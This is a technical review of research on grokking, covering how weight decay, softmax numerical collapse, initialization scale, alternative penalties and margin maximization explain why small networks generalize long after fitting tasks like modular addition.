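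- *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) trained networks with about 12,000 parameters on addition modulo 10. The share of runs that grokked was 20% at λ = 0, 27% at 0.01, 90% at 0.1 and zero at 1.
- Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition*, saw late grokking at λ = 0.1, earlier grokking at 2, and none at 10 or 50.

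The values of λ aren't comparable across these studies because the optimizers and learning rates differ. That explains how 0.001 could be too much in one experiment while λ = 1 worked well for Nanda and colleagues.

### The same circuit for other operations

Modular addition is a special case of combining the elements of a group, a set with an operation that can be undone. The 120 possible shuffles of five cards also form a group. One shuffle followed by another is again a shuffle, but the order matters, unlike in addition.

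In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained small networks on this task and found a general version of the rotation circuit. The network represents each element as a matrix, so that multiplying the matrices for a and b gives the matrix for a followed by b. It then compares the product with each possible answer. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations, and their entries are the cosines and sines that Nanda and colleagues found.

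Over 50 random seeds, these networks also fitted the training data early and generalized much later. The one that Chughtai and colleagues examined closely used two kinds of matrix. One was a single number, +1 or −1, which records whether a shuffle amounts to an even or odd number of swaps, and the other was a 4 × 4 matrix. Together they took up 17 of the 120 dimensions available to the embedding and explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits. The choice of matrices, like the choice of frequencies, varied from seed to seed, so a probe for even or odd shuffles could succeed on one network and do badly on another that solves the same task equally well.

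### Weight norm and program length

Circuit efficiency treats the weight norm as the price of a function. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proves that for one type of network this price depends almost entirely on the length of the shortest computer program for the function. Mathematicians call that length the function's Kolmogorov complexity, K. For very complex functions, the smallest possible sum of squared weights approaches

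δ² · K / log₂ K

where δ is the smallest nonzero size a weight can have. The proof compares programs and networks in both directions:

1. A network can be turned into a program that lists its nonzero weights. If there are n of them, giving the position of each takes about log₂ n bits, so the program needs about n · log₂ n bits. A function with a long shortest program therefore needs many nonzero weights, and each adds at least δ² to the sum of squares.
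2. A program can be turned into a network by storing its bits in the positions of the nonzero entries of a large, mostly empty matrix. Each nonzero weight then stores about log₂ K bits. Additional circuits read the bits and run them, and for long programs they add almost nothing to the total.

The two bounds meet for large K. This fits the explanation of the two circuits well. A random answer between 0 and 112 takes about 6.8 bits to record, so a program that memorizes 1,000 answers needs about 6,800 bits, and one that memorizes 2,000 needs twice that. The program for modular addition stays the same length. If the formula held at this size, going from 1,000 to 2,000 answers would raise the memorizing network's sum of squared weights by a factor of about 1.9.

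However, the theorem applies only to networks that run the same block repeatedly, with memory that can grow without limit and weights of fixed precision. The networks in the grokking experiments apply their layers only once. For ordinary networks, Musat cites a 2025 result by Jacot that relates the weight norm to the size of a logic circuit, with looser bounds. The theorem also describes the best possible network, which gradient descent may never find.

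The weight norm of a trained network depends on λ as well as on the complexity of the task. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) found that networks with the same settings grokked at weight norms within a few percent of each other. This norm rose from 42 for addition modulo 29 to 67 for addition modulo 97, as one might expect for a harder task, but it also fell from 63 to 49 when λ rose from 0.3 to 3.

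Program length depends only on what a function outputs, which is the more important limit for linear readability. Two networks can compute the same function even if one represents a latent variable along a straight line and the other represents it around a circle. A preference for short programs helps explain why a network learns a rule, but it doesn't imply that a linear probe can read the quantities in that rule.

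### Probes at different values of λ

Few grokking studies measure linear readability directly, and hardly any do so at several values of λ. *Towards Understanding Grokking* (2022) varied the weight decay on the layers after the embedding and found that a moderate amount made generalization much faster. It also found that the embeddings formed a circle when the network generalized perfectly, but a plot of the embeddings doesn't measure how accurately a linear probe can read the latent variable.

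*Two Speeds of Learning* (Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues, 2026) fitted linear probes throughout training on modular addition, shuffles and another task. It also measured how few random dimensions were enough to keep the answers linearly separable. On test inputs, 5–50% of the total improvement in this measure came before test accuracy began to rise, so the features were improving while the network still seemed only to memorize. The probes predicted the target, and the paper compared stages of training rather than strengths of weight decay. In *Deep Grokking* (2024), the probes at each layer also predicted the target, which was the class of a handwritten digit.

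An exception is Xu (2026), in *The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge*. A small transformer read strings of balanced brackets and had to give the depth at each position, meaning the number of brackets still open. It trained on only 50 strings. With λ = 1 it grokked on all three seeds, and with λ = 0 on none. Xu then took a network that had grokked, continued training it at four values of λ, and fitted linear probes for depth:

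| λ after grokking | Test accuracy | R² of linear probe | Weight norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.973 | 0.987 | 40.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.972 | 0.898 | 17.7 |
| 1 | 0.982 | 0.851 | 15.3 |
| 2 | 0.985 | 0.709 | 14.3 |

More weight decay made depth harder to read linearly, although the network still encoded it, since a small nonlinear probe scored 0.99 throughout. Depth was also easier to read linearly from networks that had only memorized than from those that had generalized, with an R² of 0.95 against 0.71. So weight decay doesn't necessarily favour the circuit that is easiest to read with a linear probe. Depth was a target here, but the network only had to pick the right value out of 13, which doesn't require the values to lie along a line.

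The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. A quadratic probe scored only 0.59, below the linear one, even though it can represent any linear probe by setting its quadratic coefficients to zero. This suggests that too little data or too strong a penalty lowered the probes' scores. The weights also shrank as λ rose, so if the probe used a fixed ridge penalty, smaller features could explain part of the drop.

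## How does weight decay reshape a network that already fits its data?

Weight decay keeps changing a network after the training loss has stopped falling. It moves the weights towards the smallest-norm solution that still fits the data, and it leaves a small error from which the hidden layers can learn features of the task. Both effects take time roughly proportional to 1/λ, where λ is the weight decay coefficient, so a network with little weight decay can fit its data for a long time before it generalizes. These mechanisms describe how the weights reach the solution that circuit efficiency identifies as having the smaller norm.

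### Sliding along the zero-loss set

Most networks have more weights than they need, so many different weight settings fit the training data perfectly. These settings make up the zero-loss set. Musat (2025), in *The Geometry of Grokking*, illustrates what happens on it with a model that has only three weights:

ŷ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃

The task is to add three numbers, but the only training example has all three inputs equal to 1 and a target of 3. Any weights that sum to 3 fit this example, so the zero-loss set is a plane. In runs from four starting points, the weights first moved to the plane and then went straight to (1, 1, 1). This is the point on the plane with the smallest norm, and the only one that adds any three numbers correctly.

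The second part of this path is easy to work out. Suppose the weights have reached (3, 1, −1). Weight decay pulls each weight towards zero at a rate of 2λ (the penalty here is λ‖w‖², without the usual factor of ½). This would lower the sum of the weights, but any error in the sum pushes all three weights up by the same amount. That correction leaves the differences between the weights alone, so they shrink in proportion to e^(−2λt):

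w(t) ≈ (1 + 2e^(−2λt), 1, 1 − 2e^(−2λt))

Here t is the learning rate times the number of steps. The table shows how the weights change with t, along with the model's output for the new inputs 1, 2 and 4. The correct output is their sum, 7.

| Weights | Sum | Squared norm | Output for (1, 2, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1, −1) | 3 | 11 | 1 |
| (2, 1, 0) | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| (1, 1, 1) | 3 | 3 | 7 |

The weights get halfway to addition by t = 35 with λ = 0.01, and by t = 347 with λ = 0.001. An error in the sum halves in about 0.12, so the model fits its one example almost at once and then takes hundreds of times longer to learn addition. The fit stays very slightly off because the sum settles at 9/(3 + λ), which is 2.99 for λ = 0.01, instead of 3.

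The weights with the smallest norm are correct here because addition gives all three inputs equal weight. If the true rule had been y = 3x₁, the same training example would have led to the same weights, which would have been wrong for most other inputs. Reducing the norm therefore helps only when weights with a small norm can implement the true rule, as those of the generalizing circuit do for modular addition.

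### Why the loss doesn't push along the set

Musat proves that larger networks behave in the same way, assuming a squared-error loss, a smooth network, gradient descent in very small steps and a very small λ. The argument has two parts:

1. The weights stay close to the zero-loss set. Gradient descent in tiny steps never increases L(θ) + λ‖θ‖². If the weights start on the set at θ₀, this total starts at λ‖θ₀‖², so the loss L can never rise above that.
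2. Close to the set, the gradient of the loss is almost perpendicular to it. The loss pulls the weights back when they drift off the set, but has almost no effect on movement along it.

Weight decay alone therefore drives the movement along the set:

dθ/dt = −2λ · Pθ

where P keeps only the part of θ that points along the set. This is the direction in which the norm falls fastest without raising the loss. λ affects the speed but not the path, so the time is proportional to 1/λ.

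Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, describe the same two phases, a fast one in which the network fits the data as if there were no weight decay and a slow one in which the norm falls. Their analysis is also limited to regression. They point out that in classification the zero-loss set lies "at infinity", because a network can always lower the cross-entropy loss further by making its correct logits larger. Many grokking experiments, including those of Nanda and colleagues, use cross-entropy, so these theorems don't strictly apply to them.

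Musat tested the prediction on a task that does show grokking, training five small ReLU networks on addition modulo 11 with a squared-error loss and λ = 0.0001. The weight changes matched the predicted direction best while the networks were grokking.

Another experiment shows what the sliding does to the features. It uses a two-layer network and assumes that the output layer always has the smallest weights that fit the data exactly, given the hidden activations H. The first layer W₁ then moves so as to lower

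λ‖W₁‖² + λ · trace(Yᵀ(HHᵀ)⁻¹Y)

where Y holds the targets. The second term is the penalty on the output weights. The hidden layer therefore changes in ways that let the output layer use smaller weights, which is the same pressure that makes target latents large in the last-layer features.

Musat simulated these dynamics for addition modulo 37, using 70% of the pairs for training. The training loss was exactly zero throughout. Test accuracy was no better than guessing for the first 500 steps, then reached 100% after about 2,000, and the numbers' embeddings formed circles. Reducing the norm was enough to turn random embeddings into the cosines and sines of the generalizing circuit.

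### The gradient that reaches the hidden layer

*Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (Tian, 2025) approaches the problem through the gradient. A hidden layer learns from errors that the output layer passes back. If the output layer fits the training data perfectly, there are no errors to pass back, and it isn't obvious how the hidden layer could keep learning.

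A single feature shows the answer. Let the feature be a, the readout weight b and the target 4, so the network has to make ab = 4. Hold a at 1 and let b minimize

(4 − ab)²/2 + (λ/2) · b²

The best b is 4/(1 + λ), slightly less than 4. This leaves an error of 4λ/(1 + λ), and the push on the feature is the error times b, or 16λ/(1 + λ)².

| λ | Error left | Push on the feature |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
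| 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| 0.01 | 0.040 | 0.157 |

Without weight decay, the feature stops changing once the readout fits the target exactly. Weight decay keeps the readout slightly short of the target, so the feature continues to receive a gradient proportional to the decay strength λ.

Tian proves a general version for a two-layer network with a squared-error loss. Let F be the hidden activations, V the readout weights and Y the labels, with the average subtracted from each label column. The hidden layer receives the gradient (Y − FV)Vᵀ. If the hidden layer is still random and wide, and V has settled, this is approximately

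λ / ((Kc₁ + λ)(nc₂ + λ)) · YYᵀF

where K is the number of hidden units, n is the number of training examples, and c₁ and c₂ depend on the nonlinear function. For small λ, the whole expression is proportional to λ.

The matrix YYᵀ is what makes this gradient useful. Its entry for two examples is large when they have the same answer, so the gradient pushes a unit towards similar activations on those examples. The training process has three stages:

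- In lazy learning, the output layer fits the training data using random hidden features, which hardly change.
- In independent feature learning, the remaining gradient trains each hidden unit separately.
- In interactive feature learning, units with similar activations push each other apart, and the gradient shifts to whatever features are still missing.

### What the hidden units learn

During independent feature learning, the input weights u of each hidden unit climb an energy function:

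E(u) = ½ · ‖Yᵀσ(Xu)‖²

where X holds the inputs and σ is the nonlinear function. To find the energy, add up the unit's activation over all the examples that share an answer, subtract what the average activation would give, and square the result. Then add up the squares for all the answers and halve the total. A unit has high energy if its activation varies strongly from one answer to another.

For addition modulo an odd number M, with σ(x) = x², Tian proves that every peak of this function is a Fourier feature with a single frequency. To see why such a feature does well, take a unit that adds cos(wa) and cos(wb) and squares the sum, where w = 2πk/M for some frequency k:

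(cos wa + cos wb)² = cos² wa + cos² wb + cos w(a + b) + cos w(a − b)

Averaging this over all pairs with the same answer c gives 1 + cos(wc), because the two squares average ½ each and the last term averages zero. The unit's average activation therefore varies as a cosine of the answer. Without the squaring, the average would be zero for every answer, and the unit would have no gradient to follow.

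Nanda and colleagues found these features in their trained transformer. Under idealized conditions, a network can produce every answer with 2M − 2 such units, whereas it would need M² units to memorize each pair with a separate unit. For M = 71, these totals are 140 and 5,041.

Which features are peaks also depends on the amount of training data. Fourier features remain peaks if the training set has at least a constant times M · log M pairs. With too little data, the peaks can become features that memorize particular pairs. The boundary in the experiments closely followed this formula, so a smaller share of the pairs was enough as M grew. This offers another explanation of the critical dataset size that Varma and colleagues found, based on which features the gradient leads to rather than on the weight norms of complete circuits.

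In the main experiment, Tian trained a network with 2,048 hidden units on addition modulo 71, using 2,016 of the 5,041 pairs (40%) for training. Tian compared weight decay of λ = 0.0002 with λ = 0, using 15 random seeds. The network grokked only with weight decay. From around the hundredth pass through the data, the gradient reaching the hidden layer was larger with weight decay than without it. The output weights changed most at first and the hidden weights later, as the theory predicts.

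The hidden units slightly outnumber the training pairs, so the output layer can fit those pairs from random features alone. A linear probe on those features could also fit the training pairs, but it would fail on new ones. Once the units have become Fourier features, a probe should be able to read the cosine of the sum for pairs outside the training set. In this experiment, weight decay therefore probably affected whether the cosine was linearly decodable, and not only how much of the representation the cosine filled.

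Tian stresses that weight decay is sufficient but not necessary for this kind of learning. The hidden layer also gets a useful gradient before the output layer finishes fitting, and other changes to training, such as a modified softmax, can prolong that period.

### How far do the two mechanisms agree?

In a two-layer network with a squared-error loss, the penalty and the remaining error give nearly the same push on the hidden layer when λ is small. For the feature a with a target of 4, a perfect fit needs b = 4/a, which adds a penalty of (λ/2) · (4/a)², or 8λ/a². At a = 1, increasing a lowers this penalty at a rate of 16λ, while the push from the remaining error was 16λ/(1 + λ)². If the feature itself also decays, it stops growing at a = 2, where b is also 2, because these values have the smallest norm of any a and b whose product is 4.

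The full formulas agree too. Differentiating Musat's penalty on the output weights gives a push on the hidden activations proportional to

λ · (HHᵀ)⁻¹YYᵀ(HHᵀ)⁻¹H

For small λ, Tian's general expression for the gradient also reduces to this, apart from subtracting the averages. When the hidden layer is very wide and its features are random, HHᵀ is close to a multiple of the identity matrix, and the expression simplifies to YYᵀH. So the small error that the network can't remove also moves it towards a smaller norm.

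The zero-loss argument applies to smooth networks of any depth, but it doesn't identify the features that the smallest-norm solution will use. The energy function identifies them, but mainly for arithmetic tasks like modular addition. In the energy-function account, features can also form without weight decay, whereas movement along the zero-loss set would stop without it.

Neither theory covers attention trained with cross-entropy. *Grokking as Structural Inference* (Hidajat, Stoll and An, 2026) studies this case in a one-layer transformer. The feed-forward layers can memorize the training set even if attention is spread over the wrong tokens. Once they have, the gradient that would correct the attention becomes very small. The paper bounds it by a constant times the square root of the training loss. Attention can learn only after weight decay has weakened the memorization, which again takes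 time proportional to 1/λ.

Hidajat and colleagues also built networks with matching weight norms that failed to generalize because their attention missed a relevant token. So a suitable norm is not enough for generalization, at least in a transformer.

### How much weight decay is enough?

In practice, training ends at some point and there seems to be a minimum λ that works, although even a tiny λ should eventually work if weight decay only sets the speed. Verma (2026), in *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers*, looked for this minimum by training small transformers on addition modulo 97, using half of the 9,409 pairs for training. The main experiments had 210 runs at 13 values of λ, with AdamW and a network of 0.82 million parameters.

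| λ | Result |
|---|---|
| below about 0.016 | almost no runs generalized |
| 0.1 to 2 | about 90–100% of runs generalized |
| 10 | collapse: all attention heads had identical patterns |

Verma fitted a curve to the share of runs that generalized and put the threshold at λ = 0.0158, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.0109 to 0.0200. Above it, the time to grok followed

time ∝ (λ − 0.0158)^(−0.757)

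The time fell from 1,090 passes through the data at λ = 0.1 to 83 at λ = 2, a 13-fold drop for a 20-fold increase in λ. This is fairly close to the 20-fold drop expected if the time were proportional to 1/λ, given that the theorems assume a tiny λ and a squared-error loss.

However, the formula implies that the time becomes infinite at the threshold, λ = 0.0158, while in theory weights that slide along the zero-loss set should eventually arrive for any positive λ. The fit is weak evidence for a true barrier because it took the threshold as given and estimated the exponent from only four values of λ.

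Verma's own calculations suggest that the threshold depends on the length of training. One of them compares a memorizing solution with a generalizing one, where each has a training loss and a complexity that λ penalizes. The generalizing solution has the lower total once

λ > (generalizing loss − memorizing loss) / (memorizing complexity − generalizing complexity)

If both fit the training data perfectly, the numerator is zero, so any positive λ is enough. This agrees with Varma and colleagues' finding that λ doesn't affect which circuit needs less weight.

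The other calculation asks how much weight decay the norm needs to get close to its final value before training ends:

threshold = −ln(1 − p) / (γ · κ · T)

Here p is the share of the decline that must be complete, γ is the learning rate, T is the length of training, and κ is a correction fitted to the observed fall in the norm. With p = 0.99 and T = 20,000, the formula gives 0.0124, which is inside the confidence interval. Training ten times as long would lower it to 0.0012. This is only a rough check, because the correction varied a lot between runs and two of the five seeds gave thresholds of about 0.027 and 0.028. Still, 0.016 is probably best understood as the smallest λ that works within a training run of a certain length.

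The number also changes with the setting. It was 0.0077 when Verma pooled four arithmetic operations and 0.0511 for a network without attention. A transformer with 85 million parameters collapsed at λ = 1, a value at which the small one generalized reliably.

Weight decay can keep changing a network after it has generalized. Four of 20 small transformers trained for 20,000 passes later lost their ability to generalize, all with a weight decay strength of λ = 0.5 or above. This suggests that the generalizing solution is not simply the point with the smallest norm, because the weights should then have stayed there.

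### Does it matter when weight decay acts?

Weight decay matters a great deal on a task that involves combining shuffles. In *Critical Windows of Complexity Control*, Ali (2026) trained a two-layer transformer on this task, using 16 symbols and eight fixed random shuffles of them. Each input named a symbol and two shuffles, and the network had to output the result of applying one shuffle after the other. Ali trained it on 45 of the 64 ordered pairs of shuffles and tested it on the other 19. Each shuffle appeared in training, so a network could handle the new pairs if it had learned to combine shuffles rather than memorizing the training pairs.

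Training lasted 20,000 steps. Weight decay was active either throughout or for only 5,000 steps at four times the strength, so λ times the number of steps with weight decay was always 20. The table gives the average accuracy over three seeds.

| Steps with weight decay | λ | Accuracy on new pairs |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0.151 |
| 0 to 5,000 | 0.004 | 0.151 |
| 5,000 to 10,000 | 0.004 | 0.931 |
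| 15,000 to 20,000 | 0.004 | 0.735 |
| all | 0.001 | 0.912 |

Weight decay in the first quarter of training made no difference to the final accuracy. Applying it during a window that began anywhere from step 2,500 to step 12,500 gave an accuracy of 0.85 to 0.93, about the same as applying it throughout. Weight decay in the last quarter was less effective but still far better than none.

Ali explains this with a simplified model in which memorization develops quickly and the general rule slowly. Very early on, neither has developed much, so weight decay shrinks both equally. Later, memorization is complete while the rule is still growing, and weight decay mostly removes memorization.

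This can't be the full explanation, because delaying the window by 400 steps raised accuracy from 0.151 to 0.928. The successful window ran from step 400 to step 5,400, so it shared 4,600 of its 5,000 steps with the failed one. By the theory's estimate, weight decay should become useful after 200 to 500 steps, and the failed window covered thousands of steps after that.

Strong weight decay in the first few hundred steps may do lasting damage. Constant weight decay of 0.003 or more also reduced accuracy to about chance, while a constant 0.001, which was applied during those same early steps, worked well. Applying weak weight decay only in the first quarter of training would help test this.

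Movement along the zero-loss set explains why the benefit lasts, because nothing pushes the weights back towards memorization once weight decay stops. In the run with weight decay from step 5,000 to step 10,000, accuracy was still 0.931 after another 10,000 steps without it. But neither this mechanism nor the gradient account explains why the first window failed, assuming the network had fitted its training data long before step 5,000.

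The pattern also appeared in a four-layer network, although less reliably. Applying weight decay only during a window in the middle of training gave accuracies of 0.46 to 0.54, against 0.10 for the early window. Spreading the same total evenly over all of training gave only 0.15. When SGD with momentum replaced AdamW, a middle window gave 0.99 and constant weight decay gave 0.52.

On modular addition, by contrast, postponing weight decay delayed generalization but didn't prevent it, as both mechanisms would predict. Ali trained two networks on addition modulo 67 with λ = 0.01. The network with constant weight decay generalized after about 700 steps. The network with weight decay only between 10% and 60% of the way through training took about 3,500 steps, partly because the weight decay began so late. Both ended with nearly perfect test accuracy.

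## Can generalizing circuits form without weight decay?

Generalizing circuits can form without weight decay. Several groups have trained networks with λ = 0 that fitted their data first and generalized later, and at least one of these networks ended up using a few frequencies, much like the networks trained with weight decay. It is less clear whether such circuits can form without any bias toward small weights, because gradient descent often has that bias even when λ = 0.

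Nanda and colleagues concluded that weight decay was necessary for grokking, partly because their transformer took much longer to generalize with less of it. But this delay also fits the weaker claim that something else was keeping the network from generalizing and weight decay removed it.

### How rounding errors stop learning

Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, found one such obstacle in computer arithmetic. A classifier turns its logits z into probabilities with the softmax function:

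p_k = e^(z_k) / (e^(z_1) + … + e^(z_n))

The cross-entropy loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. Before exponentiating the logits, software subtracts the largest logit from all of them, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. If the correct answer's logit exceeds every other logit by g, its term in the softmax sum becomes 1 and each of the others becomes e^(−g).

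The common 32-bit floating-point format keeps 24 significant binary digits, so adding 2^(−24) or less to 1 gives exactly 1. Prieto and colleagues put the limit at 2^(−23), which ignores rounding to the nearest number. A wrong answer's term is that small once g reaches 24 · ln 2, or about 16.6.

| Format | Binary digits | Largest term lost when added to 1 | Gap at which this happens |
|---|---|---|---|
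| 16-bit | 11 | 0.0005 | 7.6 |
| 32-bit | 24 | 6 × 10⁻⁸ | 16.6 |
| 64-bit | 53 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 36.7 |

When all the wrong answers' terms vanish this way, the correct answer's probability is exactly 1 and the loss is exactly 0. The gradient for the correct logit is p − 1, so it is also 0. Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse. The wrong logits still receive tiny gradients, but these don't seem to be enough to keep the network improving. When the researchers removed the correct answers' gradients from a network that was generalizing, it stopped improving.

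Logits get this large because a network that already gets every training answer right can still lower its loss by scaling up its weights. In a three-layer network without bias terms, multiplying every weight by 1.5 multiplies the logits by 1.5³, or about 3.4. A gap of 5 between logits then becomes 16.9, which exceeds the 32-bit limit, but the predictions stay the same. In the experiments, updates to the output layer came to point mostly along the existing weights, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.9. Weight decay shrinks the weights along the same direction, so it can keep the network learning simply by preventing this numerical problem.

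### Restoring grokking with λ = 0

Prieto and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 200 units on addition modulo 113, using 40% of the pairs and no weight decay. With the ordinary softmax, test accuracy stayed at chance. With more training data, accuracy started to rise but stopped when softmax collapse began. Computing the softmax in 64-bit precision delayed the collapse and let accuracy rise further, while 16-bit precision had the opposite effect. At 40% of the pairs, even 64-bit precision wasn't enough.

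They then replaced the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows much more slowly:

s(x) = x + 1 if x ≥ 0, and 1/(1 − x) if x < 0

They call the result StableMax. Suppose the correct logit is 20 and a wrong one is −20. In the softmax, the correct term is e⁴⁰, or about 2 × 10¹⁷, times the wrong one, so rounding erases the wrong term when the two are added, even in 64-bit precision. In StableMax, the terms are 21 and 1/21, a ratio of only 441.

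With this change alone, the network grokked without regularization, both in the setting where it had been stuck at chance and on other standard grokking tasks. Its weight norm rose substantially as it generalized. Its output weights were concentrated on a few frequencies, as in the transformer that Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered. Prieto and colleagues call this last result "very superficial", and they didn't fit probes. Still, the result suggests that a network can form the cosines and sines without weight decay removing the rest.

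A second method, ⊥Grad, removes the part of each gradient that points along the current weights, so the network can't lower its loss just by scaling up its weights. A transformer trained this way on subtraction modulo 113 reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps, without first overfitting. On addition, ⊥Grad was faster than the best weight decay setting tested. Adding the size of the logits to the loss also led to grokking.

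Changing how the inputs are encoded can make regularization unnecessary. Each number normally has its own input unit, which makes pairs of numbers easy to memorize. When Prieto and colleagues instead gave each number a random 14-digit binary code, training and test accuracy rose together without regularization.

These methods are mainly useful as experiments. When a small GPT-2 model was trained with StableMax in its loss, the correct next token was among its top five guesses 51.9% of the time, compared with 60.5% with softmax.

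### Starting weights and late feature learning

*Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, by Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), explains the delay without relying on weight decay or rounding errors. As in Tian's account, training starts with lazy learning, which here means that the weights move too little to change the features much. They argue that grokking occurs when the network later becomes "rich" and learns new features.

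A model with one weight shows what makes a network lazy. Let its output be α(w² − σ²), where w is the weight, σ is its starting value, and α is a scaling factor, and let the target be 4.

| α | Starting weight σ | Final weight | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.24 | 124% |
| 100 | 1 | 1.02 | 2% |
| 1 | 10 | 10.2 | 2% |

A large multiplier and a large starting weight have the same effect, because the relative change depends only on ασ². Kumar and colleagues found that the same combination controlled both how far the weights moved and the final test loss in a two-layer network. This could explain why earlier studies linked grokking to large starting weights.

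In their counterexample to the weight-norm theories, a network with one hidden layer of 100 units grokked addition modulo 23 while its weight norm increased. It was trained with plain gradient descent, a squared-error loss and no weight decay. Lowering α removed the delay before generalization in several other settings, including the transformer of Nanda and colleagues.

However, that network was trained on 90% of the pairs, which makes the rule easier to find. Tian's two-layer network, which also used a squared-error loss, didn't grok at λ = 0 when trained on 40% of the pairs. Prieto and colleagues found that no value of α produced generalization in deeper networks with a squared-error loss, or in networks with cross-entropy and no regularization. The starting scale seems to control when a network generalizes, but only in settings where the network can generalize at all.

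### Penalties on something other than the squared norm

Other explicit regularizers can also produce grokking. Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025), in *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, trained networks on addition modulo 97 and observed grokking with a penalty on either the sum of the absolute weights (the ℓ1 norm) or the nuclear norm. They proved that for a broad class of penalties, the delay between fitting the training data and generalizing is inversely proportional to the learning rate times the penalty's strength, as it is for weight decay. With the ℓ1 penalty, the sum of squared weights increased even though the network generalized.

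The best penalty depends on the rule being learned. Suppose the rule is y = x₁, and the only training example has inputs (2, 1) and target 2. Any weights with 2w₁ + w₂ = 2 fit this example.

| Quantity made as small as possible | Weights | Output for inputs (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of squares | (0.8, 0.4) | 0.4 |
| Sum of absolute values | (1, 0) | 0, which is correct |

With 100 weights, only five of them nonzero, and 30 training examples, the ℓ1 penalty again recovered the right weights after a long delay. Weight decay also caused a sudden drop in test error, but the model never reached the right weights. Notsawo and colleagues proved that weight decay generally can't recover them when there are fewer examples than weights.

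Depth can replace the ℓ1 penalty. When each weight was written as a product of several factors with small starting values, gradient descent found the sparse solution without any penalty. With three or more factors and large starting values, a little weight decay on the factors produced grokking. This fits the earlier result that a squared penalty on two factors acts as an absolute-value penalty on their product.

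The ℓ1 penalty doesn't always lead to grokking. Nanda and colleagues found that it didn't in transformers. Prieto and colleagues suggest that the penalty may not stop the largest weights from growing, because it shrinks all weights by the same amount while the growth of the logits enlarges the largest weights most.

### Dropout and depth in regression

In regression, weight decay has substitutes for shrinking the features into as many dimensions as there are targets. It is easy to see how dropout could do this. Take two units with readout weights of 1 and activations t/2 + u and t/2 − u. The output is t whatever u is, so u is an unused part of the features. Suppose dropout turns each unit off half the time and doubles it otherwise. The average output is still t, but the noise adds

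(t/2 + u)² + (t/2 − u)² = t²/2 + 2u²

to the expected squared error. This is smallest when u = 0, so dropout also removes the unused part.

Dong and colleagues tested dropout rates from 0 to 0.8, without weight decay, on three simulated robots. Collapse didn't increase steadily with the dropout rate, and rates of 0.01 or less made the features less collapsed. The calculation above doesn't explain this decrease. It covers only the last layer, and noise in earlier layers may spread the features out.

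Their evidence on depth is less direct, because every network they compared had some weight decay, with λ between 0.0001 and 0.001. Across depths from 2 to 5, they found more collapse in the deeper networks. This shows that depth strengthens the effect of a small amount of weight decay, but not that depth can replace weight decay.

On two of the hardest control tasks, features collapsed even without weight decay (λ = 0). One of these tasks, in which a simulated hand had to move a ball, had 30 targets. The features had too few degrees of freedom to encode all of them, and the test error was high. A probe therefore can't always recover every target from features that collapse without weight decay.

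### Does the weight norm have to fall?

In many grokking experiments, the weight norm falls as the network generalizes, but this doesn't prove that the fall causes generalization. Golechha (2024), in *Progress Measures for Grokking on Real-world Tasks*, tested this by training a network on 1,000 handwritten digits with an extra loss term that rewarded large weights. The network still grokked while its weight norm increased.

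This is weaker evidence than it looks, because training used a weight decay of 0.01 throughout. The paper also describes its loss inconsistently, as cross-entropy in the text and squared error in the table of settings. In a separate run, a dropout rate of 0.3 removed the delay, but Golechha kept the other settings the same, including weight decay, so the run doesn't show that dropout works without it.

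Other experiments on the same digits suggest that the weight norm does matter. *On the Convergence Behavior of Preconditioned Gradient Descent* (2026) attributes grokking entirely to changes in the weight norm when the network has a cross-entropy loss, 200 training images and starting weights scaled up by 100. In a similar setup, Prieto and colleagues found softmax collapse on nearly all examples from the beginning of training. The network stayed stuck unless weight decay reduced the norm enough for learning to resume. Perhaps the norm mattered there only because the starting weights were far too large for the computer's arithmetic.

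*Grokking in the Ising Model* (2025), which uses data from a physical model of magnetism, reports no grokking with ordinary starting weights and no weight decay. But the runs that did grok used both weight decay and a different scale of starting weights, so either could have caused the grokking.

### The hidden preference for small norms

The main objection to all this evidence is that the size of the weights can still affect which solution training finds when λ = 0. Jacot and colleagues describe the bias of gradient descent on cross-entropy as "essentially the same" as that of an L2 penalty.

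The argument uses the margin, which is the correct logit minus the largest wrong one, taken for the training example where this is smallest. Scaling up the weights raises it, so for a network of L layers without added constants, we use

normalized margin = margin / ‖θ‖^L

If a circuit in a network with L layers needs a weight norm of Q to reach a margin of 1, its normalized margin is 1/Q^L. With two layers, a circuit that needs a norm of 1 has a normalized margin of 1, and one that needs a norm of 2 has a normalized margin of 0.25. Maximizing the normalized margin therefore means reaching a given margin with the smallest weights, which Varma and colleagues call efficiency.

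Gradient descent tends to increase this quantity because cross-entropy falls roughly exponentially as the margin grows. Suppose two training examples have margins of 5 and 10. The first influences the gradient about e⁵, or 148, times as much as the second. If the weights of a linear model double, the margins become 10 and 20, and the ratio rises to about 22,000. As the weights grow, the examples with the smallest margins increasingly determine the gradient, so training raises the smallest margin.

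In *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, Lyu and Li (2019) proved that once a homogeneous network fits its training data well enough, a smoothed version of its normalized margin never decreases. The weights keep growing, but their direction approaches one that satisfies the standard conditions for a maximum margin. For a linear classifier, earlier work had shown that this direction is the one an L2 penalty selects as its strength approaches zero.

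Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) proved in *Feature emergence via margin maximization* that if a network with one hidden layer of squared units performs modular addition with the largest possible margin, each neuron uses a single frequency. Other networks can also produce every correct answer, but with smaller margins. So training that favors large margins could produce the familiar circuit of cosines and sines without explicit weight decay.

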